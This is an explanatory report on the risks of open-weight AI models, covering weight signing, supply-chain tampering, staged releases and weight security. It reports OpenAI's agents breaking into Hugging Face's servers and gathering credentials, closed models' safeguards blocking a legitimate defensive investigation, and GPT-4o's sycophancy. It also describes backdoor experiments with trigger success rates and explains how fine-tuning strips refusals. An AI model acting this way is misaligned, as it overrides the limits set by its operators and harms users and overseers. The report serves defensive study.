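# Secure weight distribution, differential privacy and monitoring for open AI models

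## What control is lost when model weights are published?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's architecture (the plan of calculations that uses them) and some code, they are enough to run the model. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the weights of their leading models, and OpenAI, Meta and Google offer open-weight models alongside closed ones. A developer that publishes weights cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. Secure distribution of the weights, differential privacy and monitoring after release could make up for part of that loss of control. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record in the training data can change the trained model.

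### Hosted models and downloaded models

A language model's weights are the numbers it uses to calculate an output from an input, such as a question. During training, the developer runs the model on many examples (trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, for a large language model) and adjusts the weights along the way. Most users don't handle the weights themselves. They send text through a website or an API, an interface through which one program calls another. The company's machines run the model on their text and send back only the answer.

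Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it on their own computer or on rented machines. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, described the consequences in a 2024 report. Users can customise the model beyond what the developer had in mind, and the developer cannot moderate or monitor that use. Users also need not share data with the developer, which matters in fields such as healthcare and finance. Customising a finished model typically takes far less skill and computing power than training a new one.

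Many people use open-weight models without downloading them, through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own machines for customers. A provider can decide to keep logs or turn customers away, but a customer who dislikes its decision can switch providers or run the model on their own machines. Running the largest open models takes so much hardware and expertise that Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, expect well-resourced actors to account for most of the misuse risk at the frontier.

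People often call these models "open source", but the term usually overstates what has been released. As Tse and colleagues point out, most frontier releases leave out the training data and the training code, so a recipient can run and change the model but cannot reproduce its training or inspect what went into it. Open-weight models also have different licences. According to the Japanese technology site @IT, in *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, Alibaba published a version of its Qwen 3.8-Max model with 27 billion weights under the permissive Apache licence, but its licence for the version with 2.4 trillion weights restricts commercial use. A licence can give the developer grounds for a legal claim, but it has no effect on what the files can do, and NTIA noted that use restrictions can be hard to enforce.

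### The controls a host has

A company that hosts its own model sits between the model and every user. That position gives it six main controls.

| Control | While the company hosts the model | After publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity checks | The company can require customers to say who they are | Anyone with a copy can pass it to people whom the developer never checked |
| Usage logs | The company can store requests and answers and search them for abuse | Use on private machines leaves the developer no record |
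| Input and output filters | Separate software screens what goes in and what comes out | The developer can supply filters with the weights, and the user can switch them off |
| Bans | The company can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Patches | One change reaches every user | A fix reaches only those who choose to install it |
| Withdrawal | The company can switch the model off or restore an earlier version | The developer can delete its own download page; existing copies go on working |

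Providers do catch people with these controls. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that users had employed its hosted model, Claude, in ways that could support biological weapons development. The CBS News article *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* attributed the discovery partly to Anthropic running the system itself. The company banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. However, users find ways around the safeguards of closed models too, and a provider that sees every request may still know little about what a customer does with the answers.

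The ability to patch or withdraw a model is the hardest control to replace after its weights are published, as two OpenAI releases from 2025 illustrate. In April OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to a previous version. The change reached every user because they all depended on OpenAI's machines. In August OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. Nobody has reported that gpt-oss-120b needed a recall. If it ever did, OpenAI could stop offering the files and publish a better version, but people who already had the old one could keep using and sharing it.

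Some developers release weights without even a download page they control. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol in which users pass pieces of a file to one another, so no single party controls its distribution.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute wrote that developers permanently lose these options once weights are public. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterward. Most research on what models can do uses models already on the market, so, as NTIA observed, the evidence that would justify holding a model back may appear only after its release.

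### Why safety training does not fill the gap

Developers give most models safety training, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests, and this training is still reflected in the weights that people download. But anyone who has the weights can change them by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data. Casper and colleagues write that a user can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning, so a realistic defence can only make doing so burdensome.

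Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Tse and colleagues report that this has happened when developers used ordinary, harmless datasets, so a firm that adapts an open model to its own trade may make it less safe without noticing. Others remove the refusals on purpose and share the result. CBS News counted more than 8,000 entries when searching Hugging Face for a common label for such models.

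Researchers have tried to build models that resist such changes. They usually measure resistance by how many training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) it takes for the unwanted behaviour to return. Ordinary safety training and "unlearning" (training meant to remove particular knowledge) have consistently failed within dozens of steps. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other teams attacked these methods, the greatest resistance Casper and colleagues knew of was "only around several hundred steps".

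Those two figures use different units. A step normally processes a batch of examples, so the gap between the inventors' claims and the outside tests is probably smaller than it looks. The practical conclusion is still the same, because Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The attacker also needs suitable training data, and nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

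A more promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. This has worked for whole scientific fields, notably knowledge relevant to biological weapons, but one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. Even a model that never learned a subject can answer questions about it from a textbook or paper that the user supplies.

### The harms, and the safeguard meant for each

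The losses described so far lead to five different harms, and they fall on different people.

A downloader may receive altered files. Before weights reach a user, several people in different countries have often compressed, merged or retrained them. Any of these people can insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger.

When a developer means to give only a limited group access to a model's weights, for example in a staged release, a copy may leak to unapproved people. This harm no longer applies once the weights are public, because anyone can then get them.

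Publishing a model's weights may expose personal information from its training data. Models memorise some of their training data and can reproduce it, and someone with a private copy can try to extract it as often as they like, with no filter to block the attempts and no log of them.

Deliberate misuse harms third parties, and the clearest case on record involves image models. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

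Finally, if a flaw is found after the weights are published, the developer can release a correction but cannot make anyone install it. If many applications rely on a few open models, they share those models' weaknesses and can fail together.

Secure distribution addresses tampering and unapproved access. A digital signature, a cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key approved exactly this file, lets a downloader detect an altered copy. Restricted downloads and special hardware aim to keep weights from people without approval. Differential privacy addresses the exposure of people in the training data. Monitoring addresses misuse and unpatched flaws, mostly after the fact, by finding out where a model and its derivatives (models that others have made from it) have gone and what people do with them. None of the three was designed to stop a person who has downloaded a genuine, public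 model from misusing it on a private machine.

### What openness is good for

The features that make open weights hard to control are also why people want them. A hospital can run a model on its own premises without sending patient data outside. A business can build on a model that no supplier can alter or retire, because published weights cannot be recalled. Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes from the Beijing-based consultancy Concordia AI and the model developer Z.ai, group the benefits under outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. The last two include fine-tuning for languages that commercial developers neglect. Safety researchers also benefit, since some of their work requires the weights themselves.

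Lower prices also make open models attractive. In AISI's cyber tests, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

Open models have also helped in defence. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. It used the open model GLM-5.2 instead. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, who heads the safety organisation SaferAI, called this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware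 gang can. The incident supports only the narrower claim that a defender may need a model without a host's restrictions. It does not settle whether defenders gain more from such models than attackers do, which is disputed in the policy debate over open weights.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How far open models lag behind closed ones determines how long a new capability exists only behind a host's controls. According to *Open-weight models*, the research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the average lag in general ability was about three months. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its capabilities index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

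The latest figures on how far open models trail proprietary ones are from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the scores of leading open models on one general index and found when a publicly available proprietary model had first reached each score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, was 93 days behind, and Amazon Ergo, the best open model from the United States, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

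In cybersecurity the lag looks longer. AISI found in July 2026 that on short tasks GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a closed model released almost seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on few simulations, and warns against applying either figure to other fields. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch's cyber index.

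A model can also look close to the frontier on one measure and far from it on another. At launch, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind the frontier on the general index that Raschka used. But it was far behind the leading American models when AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

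The measured gap between open and closed models may depend as much on the choice of tests as on the choice of subject. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that the private results could make Chinese models look worse than they are, because testers often ran them through outside providers, where poor service could lower their scores.

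Forecasts of the gap are less certain still. Tom's Hardware, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited a September estimate by Mozilla that put the gap at three to six months. It suggested that Chinese models' lag could grow to nine months because of tighter US rules on renting chips and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. Raschka's figures do not yet show the gap widening. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, a smaller gap than Kimi K3 had at launch.

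## How can a downloader check that the weights are genuine?

Like most software, a model's weights usually reach people through a supply chain of hubs, company servers and other users, rather than directly from the developer. A downloader can use cryptography to check that the files are exactly the ones a particular publisher released. This check cannot show whether the publisher trained the model honestly.

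### Where a file can change on its way to the user

Suppose a developer uploads a new model to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face or ModelScope where people download weights. A volunteer compresses the model to fit on a laptop and uploads the smaller version under another name. A company copies that version to its own server, and its engineers load the model from there.

An employee or intruder at the developer could change the weights before the upload. Someone who stole the developer's password for the model hub could swap the files afterwards, and someone who broke into the hub itself could swap many developers' files at once. If a volunteer compresses the weights, they could insert a backdoor while doing so. Once a company has copied the file to its own server, anyone who breaks into that server could change it.

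An attacker can also publish an imitation without altering the original. In April 2026 OpenAI released a model called privacy-filter on Hugging Face. Early in May attackers copied its description word for word onto a page under another account, Open-OSS. About 18 hours later the copy topped Hugging Face's list of trending models, and its counter showed around 244,000 downloads. The page included a script that installed software for stealing information. The security company HiddenLayer identified the script on 7 May, and Hugging Face then disabled the page.

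### Hashes and signatures

The simplest check uses a cryptographic hash, a function that turns a file of any size into a short string. SHA-256, a common choice, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file that produces the same string. A user who knows the correct hash can therefore compute the downloaded file's hash and compare the two.

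The weakness of a hash check is how the user learns the correct hash. If the developer posts it on the same page as the file, an intruder who can replace the file can replace the hash too.

A digital signature lets a downloader check that the weights came from the developer. The developer creates two linked keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. A signing program combines the private key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key could have made it. An intruder at the hub could still swap the file but could not sign the replacement in the developer's name.

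A released model normally consists of several weight files, configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Any of these can affect how the model behaves. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a signature format that covers them all. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing program computes a hash for every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest. The signature goes into a separate file, so the developer does not have to repackage the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how the format wraps the manifest and its signature in one envelope, then bundles the envelope with the material needed to check it.

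To verify a download, the user's program computes the hash of each file and compares it with the one listed in the manifest. It then uses the public key to check the signature on the manifest. If either check fails, the files or the manifest have changed since the signing, or the manifest was signed with a different key.

### Whose key is it?

A program can correctly verify the signature on fake weights, because anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a file. The user also has to know that the public key belongs to the developer.

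OpenSSF's format lets a developer choose how users confirm that a signing key is the developer's. The developer can publish a bare key, which users must get through a channel the attacker does not control, or use a certificate, which is a signed statement that ties a key to a name. The certificate can come from a company's internal system or an outside authority. The documentation for the signing tool, *model-signing 1.1.1*, also covers keys kept in special hardware devices.

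The tool's default is Sigstore, a free service that spares developers from looking after a long-lived private key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* follows a model through the process:

1. The training system proves its identity to Sigstore's certificate authority with a token from an identity provider, much as a person uses a Google account to log in to another site.
2. The authority issues a certificate that ties the signing key to that identity. The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model.
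3. The program signs the model, and Sigstore enters the signature and certificate in a public transparency log.
4. The developer uploads the model to the hub with the certificate and a proof that the log contains the entry.
5. The hub or the user checks the files, the signature, the identity and the log entry. This still works after the certificate has expired.

At the last step, the user must enter the identity they expect and the provider that vouches for it. In the privacy-filter case, the attackers could have signed their imitation as Open-OSS, and the check would have failed only for users who entered OpenAI's identity.

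Because the transparency log is public, the company can watch it for signatures that a rogue insider has made in its name without approval. The log does not stop the insider from signing a model, so it helps only if somebody is watching and can warn users in time. The same is true if an outsider takes over the developer's account. Short-lived certificates leave no old key to steal, but whoever controls the account can request a new certificate.

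### How many developers sign?

There seems to be no published count of how many developers sign their weights. HiddenLayer, which helped develop the signing format, says two large hubs, NVIDIA's NGC catalog and Google's Kaggle, are "actively adopting" it, which could mean anything from testing the tool to signing every model. Sigstore designed its software so that hubs, including Hugging Face, could check signatures at upload and show the result on the model's page.

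Joint guidance from Microsoft and NVIDIA, announced on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026), suggests that businesses should still expect to encounter unsigned models. According to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, the guidance advises companies to use signatures to confirm that the file they received matches the one originally published, and to record a model's integrity as an open risk if it has no signature.

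This advice still lets a company use the unsigned model, which is realistic but limits the protection. As long as most models are unsigned, a missing signature arouses no suspicion, so an attacker who cannot forge one can leave it out. Signing protects users only once they or the hubs refuse unsigned files from developers known to sign. NVIDIA may soon have more influence over whether that happens. Its staff helped write OpenSSF's format, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* reported in December that NVIDIA was expected to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion.

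### Files that run code

Some model files can harm a computer as soon as someone loads them. Developers have often distributed models in Pickle, a Python file format that stores instructions for rebuilding the saved data. Those instructions can include running other code, and loading the file carries them out. Google's *The New Frontier of Security* (2025) gives the same warning about SavedModel, a format from Google's TensorFlow software.

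Safetensors removes this danger because its files hold only the weights, with no instructions that could run on loading. GGUF, a common format for compressed models, adds descriptive data but no executable code.

A safe format for the weights does not make the whole download safe. Some models need custom code to run, which the developer ships in separate files. The imitation of privacy-filter had its malicious code in one of these, a loading script. Even plain text can carry a backdoor. In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) cite their earlier work on backdoors hidden in chat templates, the text that arranges a conversation before the model processes it. A hash of the weights alone does not cover these other files, but OpenSSF's format can.

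Hubs also scan uploads for malware. A scanner can look for known malicious programs and for suspicious instructions in Pickle files, but an attacker can disguise code so that the scanner doesn't recognize it. According to Help Net Security, researchers at F5 Labs, a security company's research arm, warned that scanning by a hub "should not be treated as a guarantee of safety". The privacy-filter page reached the top of the trending list despite whatever scans Hugging Face ran.

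Microsoft does more for prominent models in its own catalogue, Azure AI Foundry. Before offering DeepSeek R1 there, it had testers attack the model and had its security reviewed. But Microsoft says no scan can detect every malicious action, as VPN Central's *Microsoft says Azure AI Foundry scans high-visibility AI models for malware* noted, and it tells customers to decide which model providers to trust. A compressed copy from an unknown volunteer is unlikely to get as much attention as DeepSeek R1.

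### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face's own servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explained that the dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processes uploads, which let the intruder run code on one of the company's machines. The agents then gained wider control of the machine, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they entered the production systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

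Anyone who had downloaded a model from Hugging Face had reason to worry that the agents had altered it. In its first account, on 16 July, Hugging Face said it had verified that its published packages and container images (bundles of software ready to run) were clean. It made a weaker claim about public models, datasets and Spaces (small applications that users host on the site), saying that it had found no evidence of tampering. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* later reported without qualification that nobody had tampered with them.

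Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. According to the passage reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content that the agents accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the cybersecurity tests that the agents had been taking. No other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces or packages were affected.

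Hugging Face hired outside forensic investigators to work on the case. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the security company CrowdStrike was helping it check its understanding of what the models had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, were assessing the models' behaviour.

The public record gives no reason to think that anyone received altered weights because of the intrusion. But this does not show what the agents could have done with the credentials they collected, and users had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation for the answer. If a developer had signed its files with a key that Hugging Face did not hold, users could have checked their own copies within minutes of the news.

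It matters who signs the model. Sigstore suggests that hubs could sign models at upload when the developer has not. This signature would show that a file had not changed since upload, but an intruder with enough control over the hub might be able to sign a replacement.

### Backdoors inside the weights

A backdoor in the weights is harder to find than a malicious script. A scanner can in principle recognise a script because it is code, but a backdoor consists of numbers among billions of others, in a file that is valid and safe to load.

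The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor, Help Net Security reported. Its researchers then ran the altered model in OpenAI's Codex CLI, a tool that lets a model work on a programmer's files. When the backdoor was triggered, the model leaked the project's credentials. The researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a model.

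The method does not seem to depend on one company's models. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the same backdoor planted in five open models from several vendors, with one small round of fine-tuning for each. Every model the researcher validated behaved the same way. The article also discusses triggers based on a concept instead of a fixed phrase. These are harder to train, but they leave no string for a defender to search for.

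Fogel and colleagues studied built-in memory, a newer part of some open models. Their main target was Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion weights that Alibaba released in August 2026. The model contains a large table of learned values and looks some of them up based on the last few tokens of the text. A much smaller group of weights then transforms each retrieved value and controls gates that set how strongly the value affects the rest of the calculation.

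The researchers changed this small group of 32.8 million weights, 0.019% of the model, and left everything else, including the table, unchanged. They trained one altered copy for each of two standard sets of harmful requests and tested it on requests held out of training. Each request was wrapped in text meant to get around the model's refusals. The figures show how often the model gave an actually harmful answer.

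| Model and input | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original model, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered model, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Another AI model judged the answers, and a person who reviewed the altered models' answers to triggered requests disagreed with it in two of 165 cases. The result also held under other conditions. A second trigger reached 67.0% on HarmBench, and the copy trained on AdvBench reached 45.0% on the same benchmark without further training.

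A company that tested the altered model without knowing the trigger would find little evidence of the change. Out of 115 HarmBench requests, the altered model gave harmful answers to about one and the original to two. On 100 ordinary factual questions, the copy trained on AdvBench got 84 right and the original got 87.

To find out how the backdoor worked, Fogel and colleagues built a model with 14.2 million weights and planted a similar backdoor in it. This backdoor fired on 96.6% of triggered inputs and 0.1% of the others. When they closed the memory's gates during the trigger, the success rate fell to 0.32%, although the rest of the model still received the trigger. This is good evidence that the small model's backdoor worked through the memory, but they did not repeat these tests on Qwen.

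Anyone can remove the refusals from an open model, so this backdoor adds little for a criminal who runs the model alone. It matters more when someone else runs the model, such as a company that offers the altered copy to the public believing that its refusals work. Anyone who knew the trigger could then switch them off. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor threatens the downloader more directly, because it leaks their credentials.

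Researchers created all these backdoors in their own experiments, which show that the attack is possible and requires fairly few resources. Fogel and colleagues say they did not try to estimate how common such attacks are.

Defenders are working on ways to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models in February. In the meantime, checking file hashes works well against the kind of change that behavioural tests miss, because a hash changes completely whether someone has altered 0.019% of the weights or all of them. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares a model's files with a manifest signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. A program that checked only the memory table would have missed the attack, because the table had not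 changed.

The Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance therefore tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior". A company learns little about a release from testing its behaviour if it cannot be sure which release it tested. For the behaviour stage, NVIDIA launched Model Risk Bench on 1 December, a set of evaluations built around the guidance's list of risks.

### What a valid signature leaves open

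Fogel and colleagues note that their program cannot detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher made or signed it. Google makes the same point about signatures in general. If the developer planted a backdoor, or if someone poisoned the training data without the developer noticing, the model will still pass every check described so far.

A developer can narrow this gap with a provenance attestation, a signed record of how it produced the model. Google recommends that developers train on a cloud platform with a fixed script and have the platform generate the record. A user can then confirm that the developer's approved machines produced the model and followed the script. This makes it harder for an intruder to alter the model between training and release. It helps less against a dishonest developer, who writes the script and chooses the data. Outsiders could inspect both if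 the developer published them, but most leading developers of open-weight models do not.

An outdated file also passes a signature check. When a developer publishes a corrected model, the signature on the old version remains valid because the old files are still what the developer released. Users need another way to learn that they should stop using the old version.

People who use an open model through an inference provider cannot do this check, because they never have the files. They have to trust the provider to tell them which weights it is running.

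The largest gap in practice may be derivatives, since so many people use a compressed or fine-tuned version of a model. Any such change alters the hashes, so the original developer's signature no longer matches, and a failed check doesn't show whether the change was a harmless compression or a planted backdoor. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that merging and compression, like fine-tuning, can weaken a model's protections without hurting its task performance.

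The maker of a derivative would have to give it a new signature. That signature would give users little information unless the maker first verified the parent model, then published a signed statement with the parent's hash and a description of the changes. A merged model would need a statement covering every parent. A user could then follow the chain back to the original developer, but would have to trust each person along it. OpenSSF's format reserves a section for this kind of extra information, and Maruseac and colleagues list training data sources and model version among the details they hope to add.

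Some steps in the chain would be easier to check than others. If a volunteer compresses a model with public software and states the settings, someone else can often repeat the work and compare hashes. Fine-tuning is much harder to reproduce exactly, and its data may be private. The signature on a fine-tuned model would therefore mostly identify who is responsible for it, which helps little if the signer is an anonymous account. If one person in the chain does not sign, the record has a gap, and users have to look for traces of the original in the model's weights or answers to work out where it came from.

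## Can early access be kept to approved recipients?

A developer can choose a model's first users by letting them use it on the developer's own machines, without giving anyone the weights. It can then end a person's access by closing their account. Once approved recipients have the files, the restriction lasts only until one of them shares a copy or has one stolen. A signature does not limit who downloads the model. Early access is therefore mostly a way to gain time before publication.

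### From hosted access to full publication

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, set out the usual scheme for classifying access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Its six levels are fully closed, staged release, hosted access, API or cloud access, downloadable, and fully open. A fully open release also includes the training data and code, so a typical open-weight release counts as downloadable.

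Solaiman had worked on an early staged release at OpenAI. In 2019, the company published four sizes of its GPT-2 model over nine months, starting with the smallest. A developer can also stage a release by audience, giving the same model to more people over time.

| Stage | What the developer can learn | What it can still change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vetted partners use the model on the developer's machines | What experts can make the model do | Everything, including whether to publish |
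| Paying customers use it on the developer's machines | How people use and abuse it in practice | The weights, the filters and who has an account |
| Customers fine-tune it on the developer's machines | What people train it to do, and how easily its refusals wear off | The same, and which training data to accept |
| Approved recipients download the weights | Who has a copy, and whatever they choose to report | Who gets the next copy |
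| Anyone downloads the weights | What people publish about the model or build from it in public | Later models |

The developer loses most of its control when the first file leaves its machines, which can happen well before full publication. Even if a download is gated, meaning that recipients must identify themselves or accept terms, the developer can't see the requests they send to the model. On Hugging Face, a developer can review each application by hand or have the site automatically approve everyone who fills in the form, so recipients of a gated model may be barely checked.

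Casper and colleagues see the earlier stages of a release as a chance to watch for unexpected uses and revise the safeguards or the release plan. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or gated access for models of intermediate risk. Under their framework, a developer can publish the weights outright if the risk would stay acceptable even after someone removed the model's refusals. The developer suspends the release if the model crosses a "red line", such as a dangerous level of skill in cyberattacks.

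### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai, which helped write that framework, staged the release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It built the model from the same base as GLM-5.2, with more training. Z.ai reports in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber skills developed faster than the company expected. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

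On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that only selected security partners would get access, in controlled environments. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that Z.ai planned to widen this group later and to offer the most sensitive cyber functions only to verified users.

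It is less clear when everyone else got access. Tse and colleagues, who include Z.ai staff, wrote that vetted partners evaluated the model first and that broader access and the API followed. But on 15 August, a day after the announcement, ChinaTechNews' *Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) reported that subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use it. Both accounts can be right if the partners started before the announcement. Otherwise, partners and paying customers got the model at about the same time, and Z.ai delayed little except the download.

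Z.ai published the weights on the evening of 28 August, two weeks after the announcement. Hugging Face's record for *GLM-5.3* shows that the download was not gated. The model's page later listed 410,074 downloads in a month, along with 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones.

Tse and colleagues write that Z.ai released the model only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations. The model card gives many capability scores but no results from the safety review, so readers cannot tell what result would have stopped the release. Z.ai also announced an approximate release date before the review was finished. Such a review can still improve a model's safeguards, but the announced date puts the developer under pressure to release the model whatever the review finds.

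Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is in the weights, so the other safeguards could not survive publication anyway. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with an interest in the comparison, but the result is unsurprising because refusals have proved weak in other open models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation published its own assessment of the model's cyber skills on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out.

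Still, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, Z.ai's partner on the framework, told Reuters he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying open weights.

### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

The American company Thinking Machines Lab has been more open about its tests. After publishing the weights of two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, it explained the decision in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* on 31 July 2026.

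The company's own tests covered cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and assessed both the models' knowledge and their ability to apply it. Other tests covered ordinary misuse, including tasks with access to software tools. The company also paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, using text, images and audio in 17 languages. The results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

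Four outside organisations got early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for breaches of the company's rules for the model's behaviour, and Handshake AI tested how it treated vulnerable users, such as people at risk of suicide. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking. Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage, and for signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it.

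There was also a fine-tuning study to find the worst the models could do after retraining. This is particularly important for open weights, because testing the model as released misses what an attacker could turn it into.

The company decided to publish Inkling because it judged that the model was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use.

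This standard makes sense for a model behind the frontier, since withholding it would protect few people from risks they don't already face. But each release changes the point of comparison. Now that GLM-5.3 is public, another developer could publish a model that is equally good at hacking and add little risk by this measure. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk over successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

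The comparison also offers little reassurance about a model that outperforms other open models, as Z.ai says GLM-5.3 did on several cyber tests. For models with serious risks, Thinking Machines proposes stages of monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and access for vetted defenders, each opening only when the evidence supports it. Its proposal does not specify a level of risk that would stop it from opening the next stage.

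### Guarding weights before publication

A staged release can fail if someone steals the weights before the developer has decided whether to publish them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, provides the best-known scale for judging how well weights are protected. It identifies 38 ways to attack a system that holds weights and sets out five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system at that level could probably stop.

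| Security level | Attacker that the system can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies and similar bodies |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those bodies |

The RAND team designed SL1 to defend against an attacker with about $1,000 to spend, and SL5 against one with up to $1 billion. They thought stopping the strongest attackers would take years of further investment.

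Some of their advice is much cheaper to follow. A developer should keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and let fewer people access them. It should also harden the software employees use to work with the model, so that a researcher can run an experiment without being able to copy the weights.

A large model's size also helps protect it from theft. GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion weights, which take up roughly 750 gigabytes at one byte each. A limit on outgoing data could slow a thief down or trigger an alarm, although a compressed copy would be smaller.

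Strong protection can be useful even for weights that a developer plans to publish in two weeks, though the developer may see little point in paying for it. If the developer's tests find a serious danger, it will want to keep the weights private, and it can do so only if nobody has already taken them.

Sending the weights to partners creates more places from which someone could steal them, so the simplest precaution is not to send the files. If Z.ai's security partners worked on machines that the company controlled, as "controlled environments" suggests, they had no file to leak. Tse and colleagues argue that auditors of open-weight models need full access to the weights, because they have to test what happens when someone alters them. The developer can still give them that access on its own machines.

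Some partners will still need their own copy of the weights, for example to test the model on confidential data. A contract can specify where the partner stores the weights and which employees may open them. It can also require the partner to report a breach and delete the weights when early access ends. The developer has to trust the partner to follow these terms unless special hardware enforces them on the partner's machines.

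### LLaMA and Miqu

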